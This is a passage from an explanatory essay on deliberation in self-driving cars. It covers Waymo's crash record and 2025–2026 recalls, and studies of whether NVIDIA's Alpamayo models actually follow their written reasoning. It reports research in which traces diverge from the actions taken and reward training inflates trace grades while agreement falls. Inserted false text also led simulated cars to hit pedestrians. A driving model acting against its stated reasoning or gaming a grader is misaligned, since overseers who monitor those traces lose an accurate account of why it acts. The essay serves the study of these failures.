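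His example is a car whose battery falls below 15%. It could recharge at station A, recharge at station B or return to base. Suppose the battery is at 14%, the car uses 1% every 3 km, and it must arrive with at least 5% left:

| Option | Distance | Battery on arrival | Driving time at 30 km/h | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station A | 6 km | 12% | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Station B | 15 km | 9% | 30 minutes | None |
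| Base | 36 km | 2% | 72 minutes | None |

The module rules out the base because the car would arrive with too little charge. Station A would take 42 minutes including the queue and station B only 30, so the module chooses B. "Recharge at B" then becomes an ordinary goal, which the car drops once it has charged.

This is a simple form of self-directed deliberation, since the car compares ways to restore its own condition. A fixed rule could also keep the car running, though "Below 15%, go to the nearest station" would send it to A and waste 12 minutes. Sifakis allows designers to work out the list of restoring goals in advance or define it by rules. A central computer could also choose for the whole fleet, using information about which chargers the other cars were heading for.

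His argument is stronger for problems that no gauge measures directly. He describes a car that still works but relies on a map several years old. To keep up with a changing city, the car has to recognise that its knowledge is out of date and set itself the goal of updating it. It could start by counting mismatches between the map and its sensor readings, but it would also have to work out whether the map or a sensor was wrong.

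Sifakis also argues that predicting the future can't settle conflicts between goals, and that settling them requires reasoning about values and norms. The school bus failure involved such a conflict. But Waymo tried to settle it in advance by changing the software's priorities. If the engineers got those priorities right, the car doesn't have to reason about the conflict each time.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "full". An agent that depends on people to notice its limitations is, almost by definition, not fully autonomous in Sifakis's sense. In an earlier paper, *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) treated autonomy as a matter of degree, with people doing whatever the machine can't. Waymo's service is at level 4 of the industry's scale, which means the cars drive themselves only in certain areas or conditions. A taxi can be useful within those limits, so although Sifakis gives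 a good reason for cars to monitor themselves, it doesn't show that every driverless car must deliberate about itself.

### Minimal machine consciousness

A stronger requirement comes from Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Cooperate and Understand*, who argue that driverless cars need "minimal machine consciousness". This is less extravagant than it sounds, because it requires neither feelings nor sentences. A car has it if it meets four conditions:

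- **Self-knowledge:** it has complete knowledge of its own current state and of the data from its sensors, other cars and roadside equipment.
- **Self-monitoring:** it has complete knowledge of how well its sensors and motors are working.
- **Self-awareness:** its state and this knowledge determine what it does. It can examine its own past, distinguish itself from other objects and detect changes.
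- **Self-informing:** it makes its state available to all its own modules, and to other cars and the roadside system as needed.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen use the term "machine emotions" for information about how well the sensors and motors are working. $E$ plays a similar role in Faudemay's equation. Livingstone met part of the second condition on Deep Space 1, though its information about the hardware was far from complete.

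They also offer a proof that these conditions are necessary. It assumes a theory of driving that prescribes the right behaviour for every combination of traffic situation and internal state. A car "fully understands" its mission if it always does what the theory prescribes. In outline, the proof is:

1. Suppose a car fully understands its mission but fails at least one of the four conditions.
2. In some situations, it may then have missing or incorrect information.
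3. It will therefore not always be able to produce the right behaviour.
4. So it doesn't fully understand its mission, which contradicts the first step.

The third step doesn't follow, because the missing information may be irrelevant. Suppose the theory tells the car to brake if there is an obstacle ahead and otherwise to keep going. The car also has a cabin thermometer but doesn't monitor the thermometer's accuracy. The car does the right thing in all four possible cases (obstacle or no obstacle, thermometer right or wrong), so by their definition it fully understands its mission even though its self-monitoring is incomplete.

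Wiedermann and van Leeuwen could reply that the conditions should cover only information that affects what the car ought to do. The proof would then be more convincing, but it would show only that a car needs the information its correct behaviour depends on. A car can meet that need without anything as elaborate as examining its own past. Their definition of understanding concerns only behaviour, so an enormous table like Schoppers's universal plan could satisfy it.

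They also argue that a car that fully understands its mission will eventually arrive safely. This result assumes that everyone on the road obeys the traffic rules and that the car's sensors recognise every object. Neither assumption holds in ordinary traffic, and several of Waymo's recent failures began with something the car may not have recognised.

### The record to late 2026

Waymo's cars have a good crash record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year, and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

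Waymo made this comparison itself, and it depends on an estimate of how often human drivers crash. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo took human crash rates from police reports in the areas where the cars operated. Many minor crashes are never reported to police, so the researchers adjusted the rates to account for them. The study covered only surface streets, so it doesn't show how the cars perform on freeways.

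Waymo has claimed an even larger reduction, more than ten-fold, in crashes with serious injuries. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, repeats a later company figure of 95%, which would be twenty-fold. These crashes are rarer, so the estimates are less certain. Deaths are rarer still, at a little over one per 100 million miles for American drivers. That rate would mean only about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison.

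Sifakis mentions a much stricter standard for safety-critical systems, about $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. At an average of 20 mph, 270 million miles takes 13.5 million hours. Even a perfect record over that distance couldn't show that the cars met the standard.

Crash statistics also leave out dangerous mistakes that happen not to hurt anyone. Waymo's main recalls in the year to November 2026 involved mistakes of this kind:

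| Date of report | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on from school buses that were still signalling traffic to stop |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but didn't stop for possibly impassable water |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed in freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals |

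The fixes haven't always worked. Waymo finished updating its software for school buses on 17 November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had solved the problem, because most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

The freeway problem also came back after a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May 2026 of cars entering construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo says none of these 11 caused a collision or an injury.

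The three cars on 9 November had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. A day later, another car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the country but kept its cars running on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway driving in five of its operating areas.

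### Which failures would more deliberation have prevented?

In the school bus case, a more complicated decision seems to have caused the mistake. A simple rule to stay put until the lights stopped flashing would have worked better, as long as the car recognised the lights. This explanation covers only the failures that Waymo described in 2025, and later ones may have had other causes.

The flood is a better case for deliberation. The car had detected that the water might be impassable. If it had predicted what could happen in deep water and compared this with stopping, it would plausibly have stopped. A hint from the VLM might also have helped, as in the example of the burning vehicle. But a rule to stop for possibly impassable water would also have been enough, although stopping for every large puddle on a fast road would be dangerous in a different way.

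The cars probably failed in more than one way in construction zones. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo blamed this on the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both.

If a car doesn't recognise that a lane is closed, comparing more trajectories won't help, because it will treat the lane as open in every comparison. The validation layer may make the same mistake, as Faudemay's second network could. Interpreting signs, cones and parked lorries together is closer to what the VLM does. It may have enough time, since a car doing 65 mph takes nearly seven seconds to reach a sign 200 m away. But if the car recognises the closure and gives it too little weight, the engineers need to change its priorities.

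The failures with police are harder to explain. In August 2026, Waymo used an officer's hand signals as its example of when VLMs are crucial. Three months later, it recalled its fleet because cars didn't always stay stopped for such signals. The VLM may have misread the scene or responded too late, or the world decoder may have given the VLM's hint too little weight.

People outside Waymo can't tell which of these happened, because the public reports don't include the VLM's hints or the trajectories the car considered. On the forms for the school bus, flood and first construction-zone recalls, the field for the cause is blank, though Waymo gives partial explanations elsewhere on two of them. A good test would be to replay each incident in Waymo's simulator with the VLM switched off, working normally, and given extra time to respond. If the car made the same mistake in all three cases, more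 of this kind of deliberation wouldn't have prevented it.

Cars can also check too much. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm first. So many cars sent requests at once that replies were delayed, and some cars blocked the road while they waited. Like the cautious agents in Tileworld, they lost time by checking decisions they could already make.

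### Was Faudemay right about cars?

Faudemay's remark was about cars that aren't reflexive, so strictly speaking it doesn't apply to Waymo's. If we extend it to reflexive cars, whether it holds depends on the kind of deliberation.

The remark is wrong about Waymo's present cars if planning counts as deliberation, because they check the predicted results of a trajectory before following it. Showing that every driverless car must plan is harder. A large enough network might learn to produce good trajectories directly, although it might also learn to plan internally, as the Sokoban networks did. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that single-network systems couldn't meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. Waymo has tried such systems, so its view deserves some weight. But Axios points out that a standard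 favouring long testing and lots of driving data gives Waymo an advantage over its newer rivals.

Faudemay seems to have been right that ordinary driving doesn't need verbal deliberation. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, three years before Google released Gemini, so its cars must have driven for years without the present VLM. Phoenix's roads are relatively easy, though, and harder cities and stranger scenes may require reasoning in words. We can't tell from Waymo's safety figures, because the company hasn't published separate crash rates for cars with and without the VLM.

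The cars seem to do less self-directed deliberation than any other kind. They need to detect their own faults and find somewhere safe to stop, but fixed responses could cover many of the faults engineers have anticipated. They are much less able to judge whether they are fit to drive on a whole category of road. In November 2026, the DMV and Waymo's staff made that judgement about freeways, after the cars had repeatedly driven into closed lanes.

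## Driving models that write out their reasoning before they act

The chip company NVIDIA has published driving models, called Alpamayo, that write sentences before choosing a path. Outside researchers can download these models, so they have replaced, deleted or hidden the sentences and measured how the driving changed. Nobody outside Waymo can change the output of the slower model in its cars, and the company hasn't said whether that model writes sentences. Crash records can't provide this evidence either, because they don't show whether a car's reasoning affected its actions.

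### From camera images to a path

In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Wang, Luo and colleagues describe a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and produces both text and movements. It makes each decision roughly like this:

1. The model receives images from two forward-facing cameras and a record of the car's own movement over the last two seconds. It may also receive a route instruction.
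2. A vision encoder turns each image into about 160 tokens, so that the next network can process images and words together.
3. A language model writes a short reasoning trace, for example that the car should nudge to the right to avoid construction barriers.
4. Another network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, one for each tenth of a second.
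5. The software converts these into a trajectory, the positions the car should reach over the next six seconds or so.

The action expert uses a method called flow matching. At each step, it estimates which way its current numbers should change and moves them part of the way:

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta v$$

Here $a_t$ is the current list of accelerations and curvatures, $v$ is the estimated change and $\delta$ is the step size. Suppose one number starts at a random value of 1 and should end at −2, which means braking at 2 m/s². The change is −3, so with five steps of size 0.2 the number goes to 0.4, −0.2, −0.8, −1.4 and finally −2. (The real network estimates the change again at every step, and adjusts all 128 numbers together.)

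When the action expert generates the trajectory, it draws on the language model's internal record of what that model has processed. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), this record covers the images, the prompt and the car's recent motion as well as the reasoning trace. The trace can therefore affect the trajectory, but the images can also affect it directly.

Because the sentences feed into the computation that produces the trajectory, the model deliberates verbally in Faudemay's sense. But it mostly doesn't plan in words, since a typical trace gives one decision and its causes without comparing that decision with an alternative. The traces are also about the road and the next manoeuvre, not about whether the model is fit to drive or should change its goals.

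Writing out the reasoning takes up most of the computing time. In NVIDIA's test on a powerful graphics card, the whole process took 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write a trace of 40 tokens. A version that produced only a trajectory took 29 milliseconds. At 30 mph, a car travels about 0.9 m in the extra 70 milliseconds. A trace twice as long would bring the total to about 169 milliseconds, over the 100 that NVIDIA treats as the usual limit for real-time driving. In the 10-billion-parameter release, generating text accounts for 78.5% of the running time, according to *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

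### Explaining what a driver did

NVIDIA used 700,000 video segments of people driving to teach the model to reason. Each segment was paired with a written explanation of the driver's decision. An annotator first looked at the two seconds before the driver changed speed or direction and listed what might have caused the change. The annotator then watched the next six seconds, picked the driver's decision from a fixed list, and wrote a sentence linking it to its causes. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the explanations, and AI models such as GPT-5 produced the rest.

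Annotators can see what a driver did, but they have to guess why. If a driver slowed down to look for a parking space, an annotator might write that they slowed for a pedestrian on the pavement. A model trained on this data learns to write plausible explanations and to drive like a person, but it doesn't necessarily learn to use those explanations to drive well.

When NVIDIA trained the model further with rewards, another AI model graded each reasoning trace from 0 to 5 against the reference explanation. Rewarding only this grade raised it from 3.1 to 4.5, but the traces then matched the trajectories less often (the agreement score fell from 0.62 to 0.53), and the average error of the most likely trajectory grew from 2.12 m to 2.19 m. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement between trace and trajectory, the agreement score rose to 0.85 and the error fell to 1.92 m.

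### The comparison with a model that doesn't reason

The main evidence that reasoning helps comes from two small models, with half a billion parameters each, trained on the same driving data. One learned to output only trajectories, and the other learned to write a reasoning trace first. On a set of hard cases, the average error over six seconds was 0.994 m for the trajectory-only model and 0.868 m for the reasoning model, about 13% lower. On more ordinary cases, the error fell less, from 0.834 m to 0.794 m.

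These errors are lower than they would be on the road because each model produced six trajectories per scene and was scored only on the one closest to the human driver's path. If the six were off by 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.0 m, the score would be 0.9 m, but a real car has to pick one without knowing which is best.

NVIDIA trained a third model to output short labels such as "gentle decelerate", without causes, before the trajectory. Its error on the hard cases was 0.928 m, so about half of the improvement came from naming the manoeuvre and the rest from explaining it.

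The researchers then let the models drive in a simulator built from recordings of real roads, using 75 difficult scenarios of 20 seconds each. The paper's versions differ on the result. The abstract for the latest one, dated 7 January 2026, credits the reasoning model with a 35% reduction in close encounters with other road users. Another version credits it with a 35% reduction in how often the car left the road and a 25% reduction in close encounters, and gives these figures:

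| Share of scenarios | Trajectory only | With reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car left the road | 17% | 11% | 35% |
| Close encounter | 4% | 3% | 25% |

The test had only 75 scenarios. The car left the road in about 13 of them with one model and 8 with the other, and had close encounters in about 3 and 2. The stated uncertainties for close encounters are 3 and 2 percentage points, so that difference could easily be chance. The two models averaged almost the same distance between incidents, 0.86 km and 0.87 km, when close encounters the car hadn't caused were excluded. NVIDIA also tested a car on city streets without human intervention, but gives no distances or incident rates.

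The improvement, if real, could support three different claims. Training on explanations might teach a network to identify what matters in a scene, which could help even if the network wrote no trace while driving. Writing the trace while driving might itself help. Or the trace might be necessary, so that no model could drive as well without one. NVIDIA's comparison can't separate the benefit of training on explanations from the benefit of writing the trace, because the reasoning model had both and the other model had neither.

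*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to suspect that some of the benefit of training with rewards does not come from better reasoning traces. It uses 200 scenes to compare Alpamayo before and after this training. The later version's trajectories were often closer to the human driver's even where an annotator judged its traces equal or worse.

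NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. Alpamayo 1.5 has the same basic design as R1 but uses a stronger language model and more training data. It was also trained further with rewards to make its traces and actions agree. Most of the experiments on whether the trace affects the driving use Alpamayo 1.5.

### Replacing the trace

An obvious way to find out whether the trace matters is to change it and leave everything else alone. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, did this at Uber in June 2026. Their swap test works like this:

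1. The model processes a scene, writes its trace and produces a trajectory.
2. The researchers replace the trace with a different one, such as a sentence about a stopped car, and keep the images, the car's motion and the random numbers the same.
3. The model produces a new trajectory from the same scene and the new trace.
4. The researchers measure how far the two trajectories differ.

As a check, they also replaced the trace with an exact copy of itself. This made no difference in Alpamayo and a difference of less than 2 mm in ORION, so the procedure itself had little or no effect on the driving.

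ORION, a model from Xiaomi and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, writes its reasoning in three parts: a description of the scene, a list of important objects, and a recommended action. On an empty city street, the researchers tried several replacements:

| Text in place of ORION's own | Average change in distance predicted for the next 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| A trace ORION had written when it braked | −0.43 m |
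| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane | +0.19 m |
| The traffic light is red | +0.22 m |

Shuffled words slowed the car as much as the original sentences did. The original trace had recommended keeping the same speed, so its meaning doesn't explain the braking either. When the researchers let ORION drive with the text about a pedestrian inserted at every step, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 m/s. The text clearly affects how ORION drives, but what the text means doesn't seem to matter.

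Someone who only compared ORION's reasoning with its actions would have concluded the opposite, because the two agreed at 74% to 100% of points along the road, depending on the scenario, and mostly more often than Alpamayo's did. They probably agree because both depend on the same images. If a driver and a passenger both see a red light, the passenger may say "stop" just as the driver brakes, even if the driver isn't listening.

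Alpamayo 1.5 responded to what the text meant. On the same empty street, text about a car or a pedestrian in the lane shortened its predicted trajectory, and text about a clear road lengthened it slightly. The effect built up when the researchers inserted the text at every step of a drive. With text about a stationary car, Alpamayo 1.5 had travelled 20.1 m less than normal after 5.9 seconds, about a third of the route. Alpamayo-R1's trajectories changed in the same directions but by much less, which suggests that the later training strengthened the connection between the text and the trajectory.

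The text probably matters less on real roads than in these tests, which used the driving simulator CARLA. Its computer-generated images don't look like the real footage that NVIDIA trained the model on. If the model interprets these images poorly, the trace may have more influence than usual. On a second route, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck because its traces mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It finished none of its four attempts with its own traces, but all four when the researchers inserted text about a clear road.

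Nguyen and colleagues also put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted the text saying the road was clear. Without this text, the car always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it still stopped every time for a stationary car that filled the lane. False reasoning could therefore override the camera input, except when the obstacle was large and obvious.

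The more a reasoning trace controls the car, the more people can learn from it about why the car acted, but the more easily a mistake in the trace can cause a crash. A second network like Faudemay's could check the trace against the images before the car acts, though it might miss the same mistakes.

Nguyen and colleagues also noticed that Alpamayo's traces sometimes switch between turning left and turning right from one step to the next. Alpamayo-R1's inputs don't include its earlier traces, so it has no written commitment to keep or reconsider. The model resembles the robot that keeps switching a lamp on and off because it makes a new plan at every step.

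### The same test on real footage

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) avoided the simulator problem by using 349 recorded driving events in the format that Alpamayo normally receives. Because a model in the swap test might react to any new wording, they also measured how far a paraphrase with the same meaning moved the trajectory in each scene, and subtracted this from the effect of a trace with a different meaning.

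For Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision in the trace moved the trajectory an average of 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did, and the end of the trajectory about 2.1 m. Blanking out the cameras moved it 3.28 m on average. By this measure, changing the meaning of the text had 14% to 19% as much effect as removing the images, depending on the type of change. Deleting the text moved the trajectory no more than a paraphrase did. These results fit the idea that the model can mostly produce the same trajectory from the images without the text, but a false sentence can still change it.

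(These distances aren't comparable with the 20.1 m in the simulator, which built up over a whole drive. They describe single predictions.)

The traces were also poor descriptions of where the car would go. In 155 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5's trace mentioned a move to the left or right, but the trajectory ended on that side in only 71 of them, no better than chance. Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured direction. If a car moves slightly left within its lane while the road bends right, its trajectory will end on the right even though the trace was accurate. But AutoVLA, another driving model, matched its stated direction in 66 of 74 cases on the same footage. AutoVLA's trajectories were also less sensitive than Alpamayo 1.5's to changes in meaning, so it is another model whose words agree with its actions without having much effect on them.

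In *CausalDriveBench*, by contrast, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's trace with ones that prescribed incompatible actions, and the trajectory didn't change. They did this in only one scene, which is much weaker evidence than 349 events, and the images in that scene may have left little doubt about what to do.

In their main test, which is more informative, they asked 13 models questions about the causes of a car's behaviour, such as whether it would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Alpamayo 1.5 got 37% right, less than the 46% expected from guessing, although answers in the wrong format counted as errors. Yet it had the fourth-lowest trajectory error. Across all 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with the quality of the predicted trajectories, so a model can apparently learn to drive fairly well without being able to explain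 a car's behaviour in words.

Some researchers hope to use the trace as a warning system. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines software that checks during a drive whether the trace and the trajectory agree. It also describes an earlier study of Alpamayo-R1 that tested whether the objects and actions in its traces were real, whether the traces matched the trajectories, and how sensitive the model was to changes. The trace is written in words and the trajectory is a list of positions, so if the trace mentions stopping behind a white van, the monitor has to know where the van is to compare them. If a model's stated direction is right only half the time, the monitor will raise many alarms when the driving is fine.

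### Taking the reasoning away

Replacing a trace shows whether it can influence the driving, but not whether it makes the driving better. To study this second question, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained otherwise similar models with different kinds of information. They built DriveMind, a collection of about 50,000 driving examples with written reasoning. They kept the images separate from what they call priors, which the models received as text. These priors are the car's current speed and position, its recent path and its navigation goal.

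| What the model used | Score in simulated driving over 3 seconds (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Images, priors and reasoning | 92.4 |
| Images and priors | 92.6 |
| Priors only | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning | 79.2 |

Removing the reasoning made no real difference to the score, but removing the priors lowered it by 13 points. Song and colleagues suggest that the models plan by extending the car's recent motion, and that the written reasoning is a by-product. When they added a sideways speed to the priors, equal to a tenth of the car's speed, one model's planned endpoint moved by 8.7 m, more than the width of two lanes. When they reversed the sideways part of the car's recent path, the same model often wrote a correct argument for turning left and then planned a right turn.

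This conclusion calls for caution because, in the third row of the table, a model without any images did as well as one with every input, even though driving requires vision. A car going straight at 10 m/s will usually be about 30 m further on in three seconds, so a model can do well on a test made up largely of such cases by extrapolating. If the test can't measure the value of cameras, it probably can't measure the value of reasoning either. These results show that the models learned a shortcut, but not what reasoning could contribute in a scene where the shortcut fails.

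*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) provides a better test. It uses a dataset of unusual driving scenes and compares each trained model with an altered version of itself, rather than comparing separately trained models. Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 still wrote their traces, but the researchers hid them from the part of the model that produces the trajectory. The planning score rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2. Both changes are about the size of the uncertainty in the scores, so they don't show that the trace does harm. But they count against the claim that it helps during driving, especially since the models had learned to produce trajectories with the trace available.

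In the same experiments, Alpamayo's trajectories were better than the actions stated in its traces. When the researchers made the traces random enough that some were nonsense, the trajectories mostly stayed sensible.

This is compatible with the swap tests. Suppose that in 100 scenes, Alpamayo's own trace changes the trajectory in only six, improving three and worsening three. Hiding the trace would leave the average score unchanged, although a false trace about a stopped car could make the model brake. The trace would still be well worth having if the three improvements each prevented a crash and the three mistakes only made the ride less smooth. Nobody has shown that the traces work like this, but the average score doesn't rule it out.

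Foutter and colleagues think faithful reasoning should matter most in rare situations, where a model has few examples to imitate. They trained a planner with a reward for reasoning traces that matched the scene and were consistent from step to step. They edited images to create unusual scenes, like a fallen tree blocking the lane, and their planner was 1.6 times as responsive to these changes as a leading model. This is encouraging, but the reward may have helped by teaching the network to interpret images better, in which case the benefit came from the training rather than from writing out a trace while driving.

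The claim that a trace is necessary has the least support. Alpamayo 1.5 and 2 plan about as well when the trajectory part can't use the trace, and NVIDIA's own trajectory-only model was worse than the reasoning model, but not by a wide margin. Some very rare scenes may still require reasoning in words. To show this, researchers would need scenes where the same model reliably succeeds with its trace and fails without it, and where more training without traces doesn't close the gap.

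### Reasoning without sentences

If training on explanations provides most of the benefit, a car may not need to write anything while it drives. Several research groups use language only in training. The Alpamayo-R1 paper mentions VLM-AD, which uses a vision-language model to supervise the training of a driving network, and DiMA, which transfers knowledge from such a model to a planner that contains no language model. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a faster model may keep the better performance without keeping a faithful account of its reasoning.

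LCDrive, which Shuhan Tan and colleagues described in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025), reasons in internal codes instead of words. It first produces codes for a possible action, then codes for how the scene would develop if the car took that action. It can repeat this before choosing a trajectory. The researchers trained it on recordings that showed what happened next, then trained it further with rewards in simulation.

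Tan and colleagues found that LCDrive produced better trajectories than both a model that didn't reason and one that reasoned in text, and that it ran faster than the text model. This makes sense because words are a clumsy way to describe motion. "Slow down for the cyclist" doesn't specify how hard to brake, and specifying that in words for every tenth of a second would take far too long.

LCDrive doesn't deliberate by Faudemay's definition, because it produces no sentences. But it is a clearer example of planning than Alpamayo, because it predicts the results of possible actions, while Alpamayo's traces mostly justify a single action. People can't read LCDrive's predictions directly, but its proposed actions use the same codes as its final trajectories, so engineers could at least draw those actions on a map.

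### Reasoning only in hard scenes

Other models write out their reasoning only when it seems likely to help. This is a learned version of Russell and Wefald's rule for when to stop thinking. AdaThinkDrive (2025) can produce a trajectory at once or reason first. During training, it attempts scenes both ways and earns a reward for choosing to reason where that leads to a better trajectory.

On NAVSIM, a standard driving test scored out of 100, AdaThinkDrive scored 2.0 points higher than a version that never reasoned and 1.4 points higher than one that always did. Always reasoning therefore added only 0.6 points, and most of the gain came from choosing when to reason. Reasoning must have made some trajectories worse, because a model that sometimes skipped it beat one that always used it. AdaThinkDrive also needed 14% less computing time than the version that always reasoned.

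Counterfactual VLA (2025) uses its extra reasoning to check its own plan. It writes down its planned manoeuvre, reasons about what would happen if it went ahead, and corrects the plan if the result looks unsafe. Its developers found that it mostly did this in difficult scenes. The process is planning in words, and also a simple kind of self-directed deliberation, because the model examines a commitment it has just made. This deliberation covers only how to drive, not whether the model's goals are right or whether it should be driving at all.

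Reasoning only when necessary reduces the average decision time but not the longest decision time. With Alpamayo-R1's timings, a model that wrote a trace in 30% of scenes would take an average of $29 + 0.3 \times 70 = 50$ milliseconds per decision. The car's computer would still have to be fast enough for the scenes that take 99 milliseconds, which are the difficult ones, where a delay is most likely to matter. The car can keep following its previous trajectory while it waits for a new one, but this is safe only if nothing important has changed since it planned the previous one.
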